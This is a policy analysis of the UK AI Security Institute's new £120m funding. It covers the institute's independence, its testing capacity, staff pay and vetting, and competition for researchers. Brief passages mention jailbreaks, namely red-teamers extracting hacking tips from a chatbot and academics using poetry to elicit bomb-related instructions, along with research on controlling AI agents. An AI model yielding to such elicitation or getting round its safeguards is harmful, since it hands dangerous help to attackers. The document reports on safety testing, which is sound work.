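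The institute's published work shows little sign of this, since its findings on jailbreaks and on the Zero Energy range are unfavourable to the companies. On Zero Energy, however, the institute agreed with OpenAI's own risk rating. A better test of its independence would be a case where it publicly contradicted a company's safety claims just before a launch and still got early access to the next model.

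The institute depends on AI companies less for money than for their models, because it could use public funds to replace OpenAI's contribution to its alignment grants but has no substitute for a company's model.

The institute also depends on ministers, who control its budget and want AI companies to invest in Britain. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham had asked the institute to publish its letter of 29 November, but a future prime minister might keep such a letter private. A statute could require the institute to report to Parliament and give it some protection if its findings were unwelcome.

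Parliament has already had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. The business committee asked for one in July 2026, and nobody confirmed it for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete on 7 September that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". De Zoete gave evidence five weeks later.

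A busy summer or slow clearance from ministers could explain the delay, so it is weak evidence that the institute was avoiding scrutiny. It matters more as a reason for caution about giving the institute legal powers. If the institute could block a company's product, MPs would need to be able to question its leaders promptly, and a courtesy arrangement would not be enough.

### Burnham's four principles

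On 30 November Burnham gave MPs four principles for AI. People must be able to control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the AI labs to do so. Finally, AI should be a force for good, with the most capable models in the hands of people who will use them well.

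Byrne told Burnham that these measures echoed much of the committee's report. Two of them do, since rapid incident reports and independent checks would fill gaps the committee had identified. Putting experts inside the labs would go well beyond the institute's present access, because the experts could watch a company use AI to build its next models.

The principles are much vaguer about what happens when a check goes badly. The government says the public should be able to trust that someone can "step in", but it has not said whether that means the developer, a regulator or a minister. The principles also leave out liability and protection for whistleblowers, which the committee wanted.

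They are not yet a plan for British law either. Burnham wants countries to agree on them in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He hopes this will produce a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. But a compact could turn out to be another set of promises. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and a prime minister can do little more until the law changes.

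The immediate effect on the institute is more work. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Experts inside the labs would need security clearance, technical skill and a lot of time, so if the institute has to supply them, less of the £120m will be left for its ordinary testing.

### The record that would settle it

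Much of this disagreement is about facts that the government could publish. For each frontier model released in Britain, a useful record would show:

- whether the institute asked for access, and whether the company agreed, refused or delayed
- how many days the testers had before release, and whether they had the final version with its safeguards off
- how many serious problems they found, and how many the company fixed before launch
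- which later incidents the company reported, and how long it took

The records would have to include cases where developers refused to have a model tested, which a count of tested models leaves out. Two years of records would probably be enough to show a pattern.

| What the record might show | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly all developers give access in good time and fix serious problems before launch | The present voluntary system, with more money for testing |
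| A few developers refuse or repeatedly delay | A legal right of access |
| Access is good, but developers launch with serious problems unfixed | A power to delay or restrict releases |
| Most serious incidents happen inside companies before testers arrive | Inspection during development and mandatory incident reporting |

Narayan's reason for silence is that the information is commercially and security sensitive. This is fair for a model that is still secret, but much weaker six months after the launch. The government could publish yearly totals for each company and let a small group of MPs see the details in private. The institute must already have nearly all of this information, because its staff ask for the models and write up what they find.

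## Whether the sum is large enough for the work

The £120m is probably enough for the institute to keep testing new models as thoroughly as it does now and to take on more work. Finding qualified people will be harder than paying them, because the institute recruits from the same small group as AI companies, research non-profits and several new government bodies, and its best-paid researchers earn far less than the companies offer.

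### Keeping the tests hard enough

The number of models looks manageable. By ministers' count, the institute had tested more than 30 by January 2026, or a little over one a month since November 2023. It can also work quickly. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

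More models are becoming worth testing, partly because downloadable models are catching up with closed ones. The lag on cyber tasks was 4 to 7 months in the AI Security Institute's July study, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Adding a model to an existing test is cheap, since the median run on the institute's hardest cyber range cost less than $500 in model usage. The institute has also released optstop, a tool that runs a test only until its estimate is precise enough.

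Replacing tests that models have outgrown takes more effort. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs in September that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. A range like Zero Energy takes five months to build, so on that trend, the tasks models can complete double in length before it is ready.

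The institute could get round this by building several ranges at once. If each range takes a team five months, it would need five teams to finish one every month. If each team had five people and each person cost £200,000 a year including overheads, the teams would cost £5m a year. The £120m could easily cover that, though it would be hard to find 25 people who can design a realistic company network and then harden it.

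Comparing models with human experts will become expensive too. If tasks start at 20 hours of expert work, as on The Last Ones, and double in length five times, they will reach 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. On the current trend, that would take just over two years. A fair comparison needs several experts, and few would spend four months on a single test. The institute will probably have to rely more on estimates of human performance, or compare models only with each other.

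### How many researchers the money could employ

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert from August 2026, gives the pay for five levels of technical staff. The institute pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, and base salary is only part of total pay. The table uses the middle of each pay range and includes employer National Insurance, a payroll tax, at an assumed 15% of pay above £5,000.

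| Level | Pay | Pension and National Insurance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £70,000 | £21,300 | £91,300 |
| 4 | £90,000 | £26,500 | £116,500 |
| 5 | £110,000 | £33,600 | £143,600 |
| 6 | £130,000 | £40,400 | £170,400 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £42,600 | £187,600 |

A mid-level researcher costs about £144,000 a year before overheads. Offices, equipment, training, security checks and a share of the support staff might bring that to £200,000. The extra £56,000 is a guess, but the total is probably closer to the full cost than the salary alone.

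| How the £120m arrives | Extra money a year | Researchers, if all of it pays for staff | Researchers, if half does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over five years | £24m | 120 | 60 |
| Over three years | £40m | 200 | 100 |
| Over two years | £60m | 300 | 150 |

The last column is more realistic because researchers also need computing and outside contractors. Even so, the institute could double its technical staff in the three-year case. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The Star reports roughly 100 employees, which probably leaves out those other teams.

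At £200,000 each, 100 technical staff cost £20m a year, only a third of the institute's existing £60m budget. The rest has to pay for other staff, computing, contracts and grants.

### Pay, vetting and departures

The institute pays technical staff at most £145,000 a year. The ceiling was the same in October 2025, according to *Research Scientist*, an advert stored by IT Jobs Watch. By August 2026 the institute had raised the base salary at the top level from £68,770 to £74,605 but cut the technical allowance by the same amount. The only gain was about £1,700 more a year in pension contributions, so top pay had fallen after inflation. Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a "tour of duty" in government, The Star reports.

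Some of the £120m could go on higher pay. An extra £100,000 a year for each of 100 technical staff would cost about £11.5m a year with National Insurance, less than a third of the new money available each year in the three-year case. Ministers might find that hard to defend to other civil servants, and the institute would still pay far less than AI companies. The raise would mainly help to keep people who want to work there but have a mortgage or a family to support.

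The institute also offers things that a single company can't, including early access to several companies' models and freedom from product deadlines. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. But staff who come for a limited stint have to be replaced. If technical staff stay for two and a half years on average, 40% of them leave each year. To grow from 100 to 200 people in two years, the institute would then need to hire about 110 a year, or nine a month, with 50 of the 110 to expand and 60 to replace leavers. The average stay is an assumption, but any plausible figure means a lot of hiring just to keep the headcount steady.

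Some of the institute's most senior people have already left. By October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had gone to co-found Resolution, an AI alignment non-profit based mainly in Berkeley, California. Researchers from the institute's Alignment Team, which ran its largest grant programme, left too. Resolution aims to raise $100m to $150m at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. The top of that range is close to the £120m the Treasury is adding to the institute's funding, which Hürriyet Daily News converts to $161m.

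Higher salaries might not have kept these researchers. They wanted a large organisation devoted to alignment theory, with a big computing budget to automate the research, whereas the institute has many other jobs. Resolution also says that a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the limits on how much money the field can put to use, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. The institute could face the same problem, since it now has more money to spend in the same market.

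Other changes in the institute's leadership mean that fairly new leaders have to plan the expansion. Henry de Zoete took over from Adam Beaumont, who was still interim director in May. Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

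Security vetting will slow hiring from abroad. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that some roles need clearances that usually require at least two years of recent UK residency, or ten or more for the highest level. A researcher who moves from California to London would not normally qualify for those posts on arrival, whatever the salary. The institute can still hire from abroad for roles that don't need vetting, but it may struggle to put newcomers on its most sensitive work.

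It is less clear whether the institute was short of money or of applicants before the Budget. In March 2026, a month before its annual budget fell by 13%, its careers page listed no technical vacancies. This suggests that a lack of money was limiting recruitment at the time, although a recruitment round may have just closed. By September the institute was hiring again, and its *Misuse Red Team* advertised for engineers and scientists to attack models' safeguards, with applications due by the end of the month.

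The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts as much weight on people as on money. It said in its November report that AI safety depends on the government's ability to "assemble the right skills to do the job". Keeping skilled people depends heavily on how long the £120m lasts. A researcher choosing between the institute and a company will want to know whether the job will still exist in 2030, and the institute can't promise that because the £120m has no dates attached.

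### What other governments spend

The institute is well funded by international standards. The Star calls it one of the world's largest and best-funded government efforts to examine the dangers of AI, and reports that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10m in 2026. In its own adverts, the institute claims to be the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

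The Star compares that $10m with £360m, or about $480m, of British government money. The American figure covers one year and the British one must cover several, so the 48-fold difference overstates the gap in annual funding. The institute's £60m for 2026-27 is about $80m, roughly eight times the American sum. Another £40m a year would raise that to about 13 times, if the American budget stayed the same.

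The money seems to have given the institute some influence. It was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos before its wider release. Leung visited the Australian government in 2025, and Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026. Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes.

The British institute has a bigger budget than its American counterpart, but both budgets could be too small. If other countries rely on British results because their own institutes are small, the British institute has more work to do. The American centre also belongs to a government with more power over the companies, most of which are based in the United States. That government's order that Anthropic cut off its foreign users required legal authority rather than a large testing budget. The European Union's AI Office is also an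 imperfect comparison, because its staff have to enforce the EU's AI Act as well.

### The gap with the companies

The £120m is very small compared with the value of the AI industry. In May 2026 The Star reported that Anthropic alone could soon be worth $900bn, up from about $4bn at the start of 2023. The institute's extra money is less than 0.02% of $900bn. But a company's value is what investors would pay for all of it, which is a poor guide to its yearly spending on research or safety.

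OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new biosecurity lab credits worth up to £200m, according to HM Treasury, which could exceed the £120m the government is adding to the institute's budget. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, because they charge customers more than they pay to run their models, but the pledge still gives an idea of the difference in scale between the companies and the institute.

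The institute does not need to match developers' spending. Developers have to pay for research, training, data centres and sales, while a tester only has to examine the result. Finding a weakness can be very cheap by comparison, and attackers know this too. In spring 2026, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Star reports that academics in Italy used poetry to get a model to give bomb-related instructions.

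Wallich, who runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that public bodies' staff and investment in AI safety are not growing as fast as private AI research. If so, the institute will be able to examine a shrinking share of what the companies do. That is tolerable while its main job is to test a finished model every few weeks, but it would be a bigger problem if the job became checking how companies use thousands of AI agents to build the next model.

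Burnham's idea of placing independent experts inside the AI labs is close to this. Five experts at each of four companies, at £200,000 each, would cost about £4m a year, a tenth of the new annual money if it is spread over three years. But those 20 people would equal a fifth of the institute's present technical staff, and they would need to be among its most experienced, because a junior researcher could easily miss what a company preferred not to show.

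A larger budget also would not change what companies choose to share with the institute. The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained and created. The institute says on its website that its partnerships give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details.

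### New bodies looking for the same people

The agentic security unit, the vulnerability centre, the National Cyber Shield and the AI Biosecurity Lab will all need people who understand both AI and security, or AI and biology. Together they get £270m. If half of that paid for staff over three years, at £200,000 a year each, they would employ about 225 people. That is more than twice the institute's technical staff, and all these bodies will be hiring at about the same time.

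The agentic unit and the vulnerability centre should also take some work off the institute. The unit can take over much of its work on incidents, and the centre can look for weaknesses in particular British networks, so the institute can concentrate on what models can do.

The agentic unit will probably compete most directly with the institute for staff. In August the institute advertised for researchers with ideas for controlling future AI agents and for working out afterwards why an agent misbehaved, which is much of what the unit will do. But the institute also said in the advert that it might contact applicants about a job in "a related government team". The two bodies could share a small number of experts if they recruit together and lend each other staff. If each has its own budget and hiring targets, one may take people from the other, and the government will have paid for two teams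 without adding many researchers.

The Biosecurity Lab may be harder to compete with. As an independent non-profit, it should have more freedom over pay than the Institute, which is part of the civil service. It will also have partnerships with Google DeepMind and the London biology company Basecamp Research. A biologist who can test AI models would be useful to both the Lab and the Institute.

Training could ease the shortage, though not quickly. GovInsider reports that more than 400 civil servants have taken a course on AI that Wallich developed with a colleague at the institute. The course gives them a basic understanding of frontier AI, which will help departments use the institute's findings, but it won't equip them to build a cyber range.

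With so many organisations hiring at once, it would be better for the institute to spend the money slowly at first. It can spend on computing, security for its test systems and outside contractors within months, but recruiting good researchers will take longer. If ministers insist that it spend the £120m quickly, it will spend more on equipment and contracts than the work needs.

### Reactions to the sum

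Coverage of the Budget dealt mostly with the AI package as a whole. Koopman quotes one industry figure, Valliance co-founder Tarek Nseir, who welcomed the emphasis on safety but said businesses needed clearer guidance. His complaint was not about the size of the institute's share, and more testing would address it only if the institute turned its findings into advice that an ordinary company could follow.

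The committee report of 18 November is the closest thing to a cross-party assessment, since the committee includes two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. In the summary, the MPs don't mention the £120m but still call for better access to talent for the institute, so they evidently did not think the Budget had settled the matter.

The institute has support from both main parties. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded it, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". On 30 November Burnham credited Sunak with setting it up and called it "a global asset", according to Byrne. This support makes it less likely that a change of government would end the institute's funding, which should reassure researchers considering a large pay cut to work there.
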